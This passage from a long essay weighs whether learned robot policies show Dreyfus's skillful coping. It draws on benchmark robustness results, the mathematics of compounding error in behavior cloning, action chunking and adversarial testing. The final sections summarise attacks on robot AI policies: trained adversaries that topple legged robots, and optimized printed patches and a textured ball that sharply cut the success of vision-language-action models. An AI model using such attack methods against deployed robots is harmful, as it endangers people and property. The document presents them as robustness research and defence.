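where each L measures the mismatch with the demonstrated actions, and the two λ values set how much the added terms count. Average success rose to 76.6%. The gain averaged about 17 points for disturbances of the inputs, including the instructions, and about 8 points for disturbances of the actions. With an outside force pushing on the arm, which training had not included, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

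The results also held on a real robot arm. On one task, π0 trained on 25 demonstrations succeeded in every undisturbed trial but in only 37.5% of disturbed ones. Training it on 100 demonstrations raised its success rate in disturbed trials to 65%, while the new method reached 92.5% with 25. At 25 demonstrations, both methods used the same robot, task and data, so the difference came from how the model learned from the data. Critics who treat brittleness as a sign that learned policies cannot cope have to explain why changing the training objective removes so much of it.

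### How a high score can rest on a shortcut

Jiang and colleagues define a shortcut as a policy that scores well without the ability the score is supposed to measure. To look for one, they built a model with about 90 million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion. The model could not read language. It received each instruction as a number, such as task 7, and learned what to do for each number.

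This model scored between 98.8% and 100% on three of LIBERO's four sets of tasks and 92.4% on the fourth, which has the longest tasks. OpenVLA's published scores range from 53.7% to 88.4%. A model that can't read can therefore do extremely well on a benchmark meant to test whether robots follow instructions. The shortcut works much less well on RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks in more varied scenes, where the small model scored 18.8% and the best published model scored 79.2%.

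Still, not every high-scoring policy necessarily uses the shortcut. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about the drops in *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-PRO*. These tests go outside the range of the training data, so a drop could mean that the policy has a real skill that doesn't extend that far.

They therefore ran a test that stays within the range of the training data. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, blocks start in many positions during training but always in the same positions during the official test. When Jiang and colleagues drew new test positions from the training range, the best of the three policies they tried fell from an average of 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. This drop is modest, but in one way it is more informative than the collapses above, because unfamiliar conditions can't explain it. The official score must have overstated the policy's skill. Even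 so, completing three tasks in a row from new positions takes more than a memorized movement.

### Varied training and walking robots

If narrow training data causes brittleness, more varied data should reduce it. Fei and colleagues tested this by training OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. The model could therefore learn to tolerate new viewpoints, so its earlier failures with them reflect the demonstrations more than the limits of this kind of network. Handling a new starting pose may require something that extra demonstrations of this kind don't provide.

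Critics might reply that the engineers only widened the range of familiar conditions, because the new data contained the same kinds of change as the test. That is a reasonable objection to this experiment, but human skill also develops through varied practice, and Dreyfus's intentional arc depends on such practice.

Walking provides the strongest evidence that varied practice can produce robust behavior. In 2021, Ashish Kumar and colleagues tested a method called rapid motor adaptation on a small four-legged robot. They trained the robot's controller, a neural network, entirely in simulation while varying the terrain, ground friction, load and motor strength. A second network learned to estimate the effect of these conditions from the robot's recent movements and commands. The real robot then walked over rocks, sand, tall vegetation and slippery surfaces without further training.

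When such a robot steps onto a wet floor, its feet slip more than usual and its gait changes within a fraction of a second, without anyone telling it that the floor is wet. This resembles Dreyfus's account of skill much more than a gripper closing on air does, because the robot responds to a deviation as it happens without consulting a description of the floor. But the engineers chose which conditions to vary, and the robot may do badly outside that range.

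Domain randomization worked well for walking but not for Guo and colleagues' arm. One likely reason is that a change in the ground soon affects the walking robot's joints, where the controller can detect it. A moved camera or an odd instruction may not affect the arm's joints until the arm has reached for the wrong place. Walking robots can also practice for far longer in simulation, whereas Guo and colleagues used a fixed set of demonstrations.

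### Tests on real robots

Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that robots running its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that did not appear in its training data, even though real homes differ in many ways at once. The version of π0.5 in *LIBERO-MOR* had additional training on LIBERO's narrow set of scenes, and it lost most of its success when the camera moved by 5 centimeters. The same starting model can therefore be robust or brittle depending on how engineers adapt it.

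Later results show steady improvement. *WLA³* (2026) tested a robot on six tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. Its model succeeded in 81.9% of trials, 15.7 percentage points more than π0.5 given the same demonstrations. We would expect a person to do much better, but the model's performance did not come close to collapsing under the new conditions.

Practice by trial and error helps too. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) added reinforcement learning to policies trained by behavior cloning. On a task that involved taking a carrot from a moving conveyor, success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 8 of 25 trials to 17. On a second task, placing one shuttlecock on top of another, success from an unfamiliar position rose from 0 of 10 trials to 7. These samples are small, but a policy that had memorized one trajectory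 would be unlikely to succeed from a position where it had always failed.

*X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark meant to predict performance on real robots, tested four recent general robot policies, and all of them still did worse in unfamiliar conditions. One policy's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. Its average progress through each task fell less, from 67.3 to 56.6 on a 100-point scale, so many of the additional failures came after the robot had done part of the task.

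### General-purpose models controlling robots

Since September 2026, several teams have tested general-purpose AI models as robot controllers without training them for the particular robot or task. The models take camera images as input, reason about the scene in words, and then choose where the gripper should go next.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks. It succeeded in 22.5% of trials, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. Its lead came from tasks that required generalization or an understanding of open-ended instructions. On tasks that required precision, it succeeded in only 4% of trials, compared with 16.8% for the best policy overall. An older model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in less than 1% of trials with the same controls.

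*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on the LIBERO set with the longest tasks. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 44%. Jiang and colleagues' small model, which can't read, scored 92.4% on the same set, though GPT-6 Astra can do a far wider range of tasks.

General-purpose models do much better with more help. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let GPT-6 Astra study training demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The model scored almost perfectly on the LIBERO family, including *LIBERO-PRO*, where the performance of VLAs had collapsed a year earlier. On RoboDojo, the extra steps roughly tripled its success by letting it detect failed actions and try again. Studying demonstrations helped less as the tasks became less like them.

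A suitable interface also helps. *VIA* (Hu, Gao et al., 2026) lets a model try out positions with a virtual gripper before moving the real one. A mobile robot using GPT-6 Astra completed 24 of 25 real-world trials across five tasks, including folding a towel and pulling a lamp chain. It started from a different place each time. In one trial, the robot could not get the table clean while holding a wipe, so it dropped the wipe and pushed it around with a closed gripper.

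Physical contact is still a weakness. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 could handle new layouts and open instructions but controlled contact poorly. *VICTR* (2026) reports a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra put a square part on a peg in 20% of attempts and never completed a sorting task. Some teams therefore pair a general-purpose model with a faster learned policy. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 48% success for such a pair on a selection of RoboDojo tasks.

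These models show that a machine can adapt to changed conditions, but they are not good examples of skillful coping because they stop to reason between movements, which Dreyfus's expert doesn't do. Hu and colleagues say their system is too slow for tasks like catching a ball. In the five-stage model, it is closer to the competent driver working out what to do on the off-ramp than to the expert easing off the accelerator. A system that pairs a slow model with a fast policy is harder to classify, since Dreyfus accepted that experts deliberate when circumstances are strange.

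### Are simulated benchmarks fair tests of coping?

A simulation can repeat a scene exactly with one thing changed, which is nearly impossible in a real kitchen, so it is useful for finding out what a policy relies on. When a bottle has been moved but is plainly in view, and the gripper still goes to its old location, this suggests that the policy relies on a learned position more than on the current image. Such tests don't show how often these failures would occur in ordinary use, because the benchmark's designers decide which changes to include and how strong to make them.

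Under the strongest motion blur in *LIBERO-MOR*, TBD-VLA succeeded in 64.5% of trials and π0.5 in 0.5%. A person would also struggle to put a cup on a shelf through a badly blurred video feed, but the images evidently contained enough information for most of the tasks, so π0.5's failure is fair evidence of brittleness. The results are harder to interpret when a patch covers 40% of the image, because every model did badly and the patch may have hidden the target.

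Removing body signals is a more doubtful test. Without them, TBD-VLA fell to 0.5% success, while π0.5 still reached 70.5%, so cameras alone can be enough. However, the benchmark replaces the missing readings with zeros. These policies have no input that means "no signal", so the zeros give them a definite but false arm position. A person whose arm goes numb, by contrast, can usually tell that feeling is missing. Some of the models that tolerated the loss may also have made little use of the readings even when they were available.

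One of the language tests, *LIBERO-MOR*, is unfair because it makes some instructions ambiguous by deleting descriptions such as "black" or "next to the plate", but still counts only the original target as correct. The robot can't ask which object was meant, as a person would.

These benchmarks leave little room for recovery or exploration, which is their most serious limitation as evidence about coping. *LIBERO-MOR* ends every trial after 220 steps, so a robot that fumbles the cup may count as a failure even if it would have picked it up on a later attempt. Most of the cameras also stay in place, whereas Merleau-Ponty's gallery visitor moves to get a better view of the painting. Some robots can now do something similar. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials, the tube that GPT-6 Astra was holding blocked one camera's view of a rack, so it moved the other arm to bring a second camera round.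 Its instructions had suggested using idle cameras in this way. A benchmark that scores only whether the tube ends up in the rack does not measure whether a robot moves to see better.

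## Why do small errors grow in controllers that copy demonstrations?

Compounding error can make a learned controller fail even when its surroundings have not changed. Suppose an arm trained by behavior cloning is carrying a cup to a shelf, with the camera and lamps as they were during the demonstrations. One command is slightly off, and the gripper ends up 3 millimeters too far left. The next camera image differs a little from every image in the training data, because the gripper was never in quite that position during the demonstrations. The next command is therefore likely to be slightly worse, which moves the gripper further from the demonstrated positions, and eventually the cup hits the edge of the shelf.

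Behavior cloning lets small errors grow because it trains the policy on states the demonstrator reached, but the robot has to act in states it reaches itself. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a policy can therefore copy demonstrations accurately and still fail at the task. A skilled person would feel that the cup was slightly off and correct it, usually without noticing.

### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

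*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the classic analysis. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert would visit, and assume for simplicity that ε is the same at every step. The task lasts T steps, and each step the robot spends off course adds a penalty of 1.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is still in the expert's states, so its error rate is still ε.
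2. The probability that it has made at least one mistake by step t is therefore at most tε.
3. After a mistake, the robot may be somewhere the demonstrations never went. A low error rate in training guarantees nothing there, so in the worst case the robot stays off course for every remaining step.
4. The expected number of steps off course is then at most ε + 2ε + ... + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than εT².

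If J is the expected total cost of a run, the result is

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each step, the probability of at least one mistake in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. If the robot never recovers from a mistake, the sum of this probability over steps 1 to T is the average number of steps it spends off course.

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
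| Runs with at least one mistake | 10% | 63% |
| Average steps off course, no recovery | 5 | 368 |
| Average steps off course, at most 5 lost per mistake | at most 0.5 | at most 5 |

A policy that sends 50 commands a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. Making a task ten times longer multiplies the number of steps lost to errors by about 75 if the policy can't recover, but only by ten if it can. The ability to recover therefore matters more on long tasks than a modest improvement in accuracy.

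The assumption that the robot never recovers is pessimistic. A picture taken 3 millimeters off course looks much like one taken on course, and the policy may well respond correctly to it. But the limit can't be improved in general. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems the total error does grow with the square of T.

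Results from simulated robots vary widely. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) tested policies that choose one action at a time on 51 manipulation tasks. The plain version succeeded in 0.5% of trials, and a variant designed to keep the robot stable succeeded in 9.8%. Policies of the same general kind do much better on some other benchmarks, so compounding error does not always ruin a cloned policy.

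### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

In the same paper, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then let the policy control the robot and record the states it reaches, including the bad ones. The expert labels each state with the action they would have taken. The engineers add the labeled states to the original data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. After a few rounds, the data might include a picture of the gripper 3 millimeters too far left, labeled "move right".

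In the simplest case, the guarantee for DAgger has the form

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterward. If the expert could get the cup back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the wrong action drops and breaks the cup, the expert can't recover either, so u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

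Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a car-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both. It is laborious, though, because someone has to choose the right command for situations they did not get into and are not controlling. A later variant, HG-DAgger, makes this work easier by letting a person take over the controls when the robot starts to go wrong.

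### When errors stay small

The expected loss need not grow with the square of T if the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons on a game controller. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by measuring error per run instead of per step. If p is the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, the expected loss is at most pT, because a departure can lose at most all T steps.

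Step 2 of the derivation above shows that p is at most Tε, but p can be much smaller. If the policy's mistakes tend to occur in the same few runs, most runs contain none. Foster and colleagues prove that behavior cloning with its usual training formula can keep p low without more demonstrations for longer tasks. The expected loss then grows only in proportion to T. DAgger can't improve on this in general.

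The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that the network can represent the expert, and that one network handles every step. Most robot policies meet the last condition, but human demonstrators rarely do the same thing twice. If the expert varies, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T.

Foster and colleagues also tested policies on an Atari game and a simulated two-legged walker. In both, the share of the available reward that the policy lost did not grow with the length of the run. The walker's actions are continuous, like a robot arm's, so continuous control does not always lead to runaway errors. But errors in continuous control can grow much faster than εT².

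### Continuous actions and stability

When actions are continuous, an arm that should move 2 centimeters might move 2.001 centimeters instead. Because the controller almost never matches the expert exactly, the probability of a mismatch is close to 1 at every step, and neither analysis above is useful. The size of the mismatch matters instead, along with whether later steps shrink or enlarge it.

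Suppose the gripper is 1 millimeter off course, and each step multiplies the deviation by a fixed number. If that number is 0.9, the deviation after 100 steps is about 0.00003 millimeters. If it is 1.1, the deviation would be almost 14 meters if the arm could reach that far. With a multiplier of 0.9, even if the policy added another millimeter of error at every step, the total would never exceed a centimeter, because the old errors shrink as new ones arrive.

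Engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance fade over time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that copying a skilled expert is not always safe, even in a stable system. It constructs problems in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and a policy can learn to copy the demonstrations accurately. Yet for any learning method that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, there is a case where the error when the policy is in control grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

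Their proof relies on two possible worlds in which the demonstrations look identical. The expert always moves along a straight line and never deviates sideways. Let s be a small sideways deviation, and let the policy respond to it with a correction of a·s, where learning has to settle the value of a. With one choice of numbers, a policy that copies the expert's movements along the line will turn s into

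(1.4 + a)s in world 1, or (−0.9 + a)s in world 2

The deviation shrinks only if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1. This requires a to be below −0.4 in world 1 but above −0.1 in world 2, so no single value works in both. The best compromise is a = −0.25, and with it the deviation grows by 15% per step in either world. The expert in world 1 would remove the deviation in a single step by using a = −1.4, and the expert in world 2 would do the same with a = 0.9. But neither expert ever deviates, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover.

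The system in world 1 would have settled down without any control, because movement along the line would have damped the sideways deviation. Copying the expert's movements along the line cancels this damping. Simchowitz and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained policies on their example. As training went on, the policies predicted the expert's actions more accurately but performed worse in control of the system. In the long run, random commands and no commands at all both did better than any learned policy.

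This result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It does not always hold for policies with memory. In a simpler, one-dimensional example from the same paper, a policy with memory can act once, observe how the deviation changed, and work out which world it is in. This is somewhat like Dreyfus's tennis player, who can tell whether things are getting better or worse.

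If the system is unstable without control, not even memory helps in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from an expert's demonstrations can suffer error that grows in proportion to 2^T over T steps, a factor of more than a million after 20 steps. Walking robots are a practical example. *Pixel* (2026), which describes a mobile robot system, notes that small errors in predicting a legged robot's joint positions can upset its balance. Robot arms are usually less vulnerable, because many have a fast conventional controller that moves the gripper to the position the policy outputs and corrects small disturbances on the way.

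### Demonstrations that include recovery

These worst cases all depend on demonstrations that stay close to a narrow path. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth, even in a system that is unstable without control, if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out and the expert can bring the system back from small disturbances.

Engineers can deliberately spread the states that the demonstrations cover. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a method in which a computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands before the robot carries them out. The expert has to keep correcting the results, and the computer records the expert's intended commands, without the disturbances. Mixing these runs with undisturbed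 ones gives the policy examples of recovery while keeping it close to the expert's normal path.

Unlike DAgger, this takes only one round of data collection, and nobody has to look at the robot's own mistakes. On simulated running tasks, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that simple noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that go back to the expert repeatedly, and sometimes better. The noise pushes the robot in the directions where errors grow, so the expert demonstrates the corrections the policy will need.

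### Why robots act in chunks

Action chunking, in which a policy carries out several actions before taking a new observation, can make a large difference to performance. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) lists as one of the field's puzzles that policies often fail completely when they take a new observation after every action.

One common explanation for why chunking helps is that it reduces the number of decisions in a task. If a policy makes one decision every ten steps, a 1,000-step task takes only 100 decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this reasoning as a frequent motivation for long chunks.

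In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with what they call delayed policies. A delayed policy makes a new decision at every step, so it doesn't shorten the task, but it bases each decision on a picture from several steps earlier. They also tried a random delay at each step. The table shows success rates on LIBERO and Robomimic, another simulated benchmark.

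| Tasks | One action, latest picture | Chunks | One action, fixed delay | One action, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO, longest tasks | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic, square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic, hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On LIBERO, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better, so a shorter task can't explain why chunking helps there. Lazzati and colleagues give three other reasons. An older picture looks more like the demonstrations because errors have had less time to build up. Human demonstrators also behave in ways that the current picture doesn't fully explain. For example, they often pause after reaching a drawer handle, and the latest picture alone doesn't show how long they have paused. Lastly, a policy that predicts chunks learns to predict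 each action from many delays, and combining these predictions makes it more reliable, much as an average of several forecasts tends to be more accurate than a single one.

The third reason explains why random delays did so much better than a fixed delay at hanging a tool. On a real arm, random delays matched or outperformed chunking across three tasks, with 50 trials per method on each. The main exception is fast control at 50 to 60 commands a second, where delayed policies could not match chunking, perhaps because people do not revise their movements that often.

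The policy does better with an old picture than with a new one partly because it accurately copies how people move. People act on slightly old information because vision and movement take time. Lazzati and colleagues cite evidence that people revise visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times a second, and they found that the demonstrators' actions on LIBERO were easiest to predict from a picture taken half a second before. But newer pictures also mislead the policy because they show the results of its own errors. This counts against skillful coping, since those results are what a skilled agent most needs to notice.

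### Maximal grip and stability

Maximal grip involves a pull toward an optimum, which is close to what engineers mean by stability. Dreyfus's use of Walter Freeman's model makes the connection fairly exact.

In Freeman's example, a rabbit's successes and failures shape its energy landscape by changing the connections between its neurons. The bottom of a valley in this landscape is an attractor, and the region from which brain activity runs down to it is its basin of attraction. New inputs are never exactly like old ones, but they only have to land in the right basin. Dreyfus suggests that the rabbit, or the tennis player, feels the downhill tendency as a tension that draws it toward a better grip.

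Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the slope is roughly proportional to the distance from the lowest point, so each step downhill removes about the same fraction of the remaining deviation. If it removes a tenth, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9, as in the gripper example. Near the top of a peak, the ground slopes away, so each step might multiply the deviation by 1.1. In this analogy, a policy that drifts further off course after a small error is on a peak where a skilled agent would be in a valley. It lacks maximal grip at that point, even if its movements look smooth.

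Stability can't be sufficient for maximal grip, because a marble in a bowl is stable and nobody would say that it copes. The pull may also come from the arm's conventional position controller rather than from the policy. If someone nudges the gripper and it springs back to the position the policy commanded, that is little evidence of whether the policy would have commanded a better position after detecting the nudge.

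Maximal grip also does not require returning to the original path. A tennis player who slips will not resume the swing they had begun, and may hit a different but equally good shot. The results about continuous actions partly concern how far the robot strays from the expert's path, but a robot could stray from it and still do well. Drifting counts against grip only if the robot's situation gets worse, as when the cup approaches the edge of the shelf.

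Simchowitz and colleagues raise a further difficulty for Freeman's model as an account of skill. In their examples, the system is stable by itself and with the expert, but unstable with a policy that copies the expert closely, so the instability comes from the combination of policy and world. Similarly, brain activity can settle reliably into a valley without bringing the hand closer to the cup, because that depends on what the resulting movement does. Dreyfus can reply that, in his view, the rabbit's own successes and failures produce the landscape. A valley that led to bad movements would not survive much practice, but behavior cloning from undisturbed demonstrations includes no such practice.

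### Does the fault lie in learning only by watching?

A defender of learned controllers could argue that compounding error is a fault of the training method, not of the resulting kind of system. A cloned policy is trained to copy an expert's recorded actions, without attempting the task itself. No human becomes an expert this way. Someone who had only watched others cycle would still fall off a bicycle at first. Dreyfus himself says that improving a skill takes involvement and a great deal of practice, in which good and bad results strengthen some responses and weaken others.

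The mathematics supports much of this reply. The result for unstable systems applies to every method of learning from the expert's demonstrations alone, so a human brain with only that information would face the same limit. DAgger and added noise reduce the problem by changing the training data, without changing the network. Even a system fully capable of coping would probably fail after this kind of training, so the failure is weak evidence that neural networks can't learn to cope.

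Brittleness remains good evidence about the particular policy. We say that a person who has never ridden a bicycle can't ride yet, not that they can ride but have been badly taught. Similarly, a cloned arm that drifts into the shelf lacks a pull back toward the optimum in that situation, even if we can explain why.

The claim that people don't learn by watching is also too strong. Dreyfus says that we acquire many early skills by trial and error or by imitation. An adult who watches someone open an unfamiliar kind of jar can often do it on the first attempt, and can correct a slipping lid even though the demonstration never included one. But the adult has spent years learning how objects slip and how to recover, unlike a policy trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations. A fairer comparison would use a policy with broad earlier training. Such training may help, but Lazzati and colleagues found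 that a LIBERO version of π0.5, which has had a great deal of earlier training, worked just as well with delayed pictures, so it evidently gained little from the latest information about what it had just done.

The remedies differ in how closely they resemble practice. With added noise, the robot learns from the expert's recoveries, not from its own mistakes. With DAgger, the robot's own mistakes change how it later responds to similar situations, much as in the intentional arc. But the expert still decides what the robot should have done, so the robot learns the right response without finding out that the wrong one failed. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback, at least as far as the reward measures success, and some robots now keep learning from their own mistakes after deployment.

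## What do deliberately chosen disturbances reveal?

A robot can pass thousands of random tests and still have a weakness that a deliberate search would find. Researchers have used such searches to topple walking robots that rarely fall in ordinary use, and to make robot arms fail by placing a printed square on the table. Whether these failures are evidence against skillful coping in robots depends partly on how often such disturbances would occur and whether an equally thorough search would find similar weaknesses in a skilled person.

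### How an adversary finds weak points

Suppose testers decide which disturbances to allow, such as any series of pushes below a certain force. Let S(π, δ) be the probability that policy π succeeds under disturbance δ. Random testing estimates the policy's average-case robustness, which is the mean of S(π, δ) over disturbances drawn at random. An adversary looks for its worst-case robustness:

min over δ: S(π, δ)

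Robustness to random disturbances and worst-case robustness can differ enormously. If pushes can come from eight directions, there are 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, possible series of seven pushes. A robot that falls in only one of them would survive more than 99.9999% of random series, but its worst-case robustness would be zero. A tester who tried 1,000 random series would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing it fall.

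Trying every series of disturbances quickly becomes impossible, so researchers often use reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second neural network that observes the robot and chooses the next disturbance. The adversary earns a reward when the robot falls, and it usually also earns smaller intermediate rewards for making the robot tilt or shake. The robot's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns, over many simulated attempts, which disturbances do the most harm and when to apply them.

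The limits on the adversary matter because a large enough force would knock over any robot. Even within the same limits, some robots are much harder to unbalance than others. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) searched for ways to make two simulated robots fall by strengthening or weakening each joint by up to half. They succeeded with a four-legged robot but found nothing that affected a humanoid. One of their explanations is that the humanoid had fallen many times in training and had learned to avoid falling.

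### Toppling a robot that rarely falls

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against two policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The first was a simple walking policy that used no cameras. In simulation, the robot walked forward on flat ground while forces of up to 100 newtons in each direction pushed its body. That is roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag.

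Shi and colleagues first tried four standard tests: a constant push, pushes that changed at random every two seconds, pushes at full strength in random directions, and a brief shove. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same limits made the robot fall every time.

One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also tried to topple the simulated robot. Each had five minutes with joysticks that controlled the pushes and changed the robot's sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and the fastest of them took 4 seconds on average. An adversary that could change its output only five times a second, to match the speed of human hands, took 1.38 seconds, or about seven changes. The comparison is still uneven, because the adversary had trained for much longer than five minutes.

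The second policy was much stronger. Team CERBERUS had used it to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition for robots in tunnels and caves, and it rarely failed in the field. This time the adversary could change the robot's speed and turning commands and add errors of up to 3 degrees to its orientation estimate. The robot lost its balance on flat ground in simulation and in reality, although the experimenters stopped the real test just before it hit the floor. When they reduced the orientation errors to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright in both.

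An orientation error of 3 degrees is plausible. On a flat indoor floor, Shi and colleagues found that the difference between a robot's estimated and true orientation reached almost 3 degrees. But the adversary also chose when each error occurred and combined it with awkward commands. In simulation, it could apply small forces to the feet as well. There, toppling the robot within the limits took at least two kinds of disturbance, and any two were enough.

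Shi and colleagues removed the weakness by training the policy further in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had lost its balance under the original policy. It followed commands about as accurately as before.

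Shi and colleagues also retrained the simple policy, with less success, against an adversary that could push only toward one side. The robot learned to resist those pushes, but a new adversary that could push both ways toppled it from the other side. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness.

Deliberately chosen disturbances also toppled a simulated robot that used model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly calculates the best next movements from equations, without a neural network. Worst-case failures therefore aren't specific to how neural networks learn.

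### Adversaries as training partners

Engineers trained policies against adversaries before Shi and colleagues' study and have continued since. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), for example, describes a two-legged robot whose training alternated five times between improving the adversary and improving the policy.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, measured the effect of such training on Unitree's G1 humanoid. The random disturbances and the adversary had the same limits. The table shows how often the simulated robot completed its task.

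| Training | Under random disturbances | Under a learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Domain randomization raised average-case robustness by 17 points but did not improve the worst case. A tester who used only random disturbances would have seen a small difference between the last two policies, even though one of them always failed against the adversary.

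This adversary received a penalty for each disturbance, so it learned to be selective about when to intervene. In one example, it did nothing while the robot was on flat ground, then intervened as the robot was about to climb some stairs. Training against an adversary that interfered constantly worked less well because it made the robot overcautious.

Training against the adversary also helped in ordinary conditions. Over 20 trials on each surface, the real robot's success rate rose from 55% to 90% on slopes, from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 80% to 95% on grass. Some of this improvement may come from the additional training, but it suggests that the adversary found weaknesses that also cause failures on ordinary ground. Worst-case failures can therefore be informative even if the exact disturbance that caused them would never happen by chance.

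### Printed patches and a textured ball

Attacks on robot arms usually alter the camera's images. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimized to disrupt a policy when it appears in view. The patch doesn't touch the robot or the objects, so the same movements would still complete the task.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed an 18-centimeter square patch in view of a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. The patch reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls, with 50 trials of each task per condition. To design the patch, the attacker needed some information from inside the model, but needed to observe only the first part of a run for the patch to work during the rest.

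Other attacks need less access. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only the models' outputs to design a pattern for a ball 6 centimeters across. On a real two-armed robot, the ball lowered average success over five tasks from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT, another VLA. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches meant to steer a robot toward an action the attacker chooses, including when the attacker can observe only the model's predicted actions.

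Neither of the two real-robot experiments compared the optimized object with a plain one. Some of the drop may therefore have come simply from having an unfamiliar object in view, which would be an ordinary distribution shift.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in simulation in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They optimized a patch using one policy, FastWAM, and then tried it unchanged on four others. The patch lay flat under an object the robot had to handle. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which choose actions and predict how the scene will change. Each figure is the success rate over 400 trials on LIBERO tasks.

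| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

For the four policies that were not used to design the patch, a random pattern lowered performance by 7 to 17 points, and optimizing the pattern lowered it by a further 38 to 56. Most of the drop therefore came from the optimization. The optimized patch also exploits something these policies have in common, even though they produce actions in different ways.

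The failures were surprisingly local to the object on the patch. When the same patch lay elsewhere on the table, the policies succeeded in roughly 50% to 91% of trials. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second one. Only 7 of 300 trials then succeeded, but in about 90% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The robots could still use their skill until they reached the object on the patch.

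### The phantom robot

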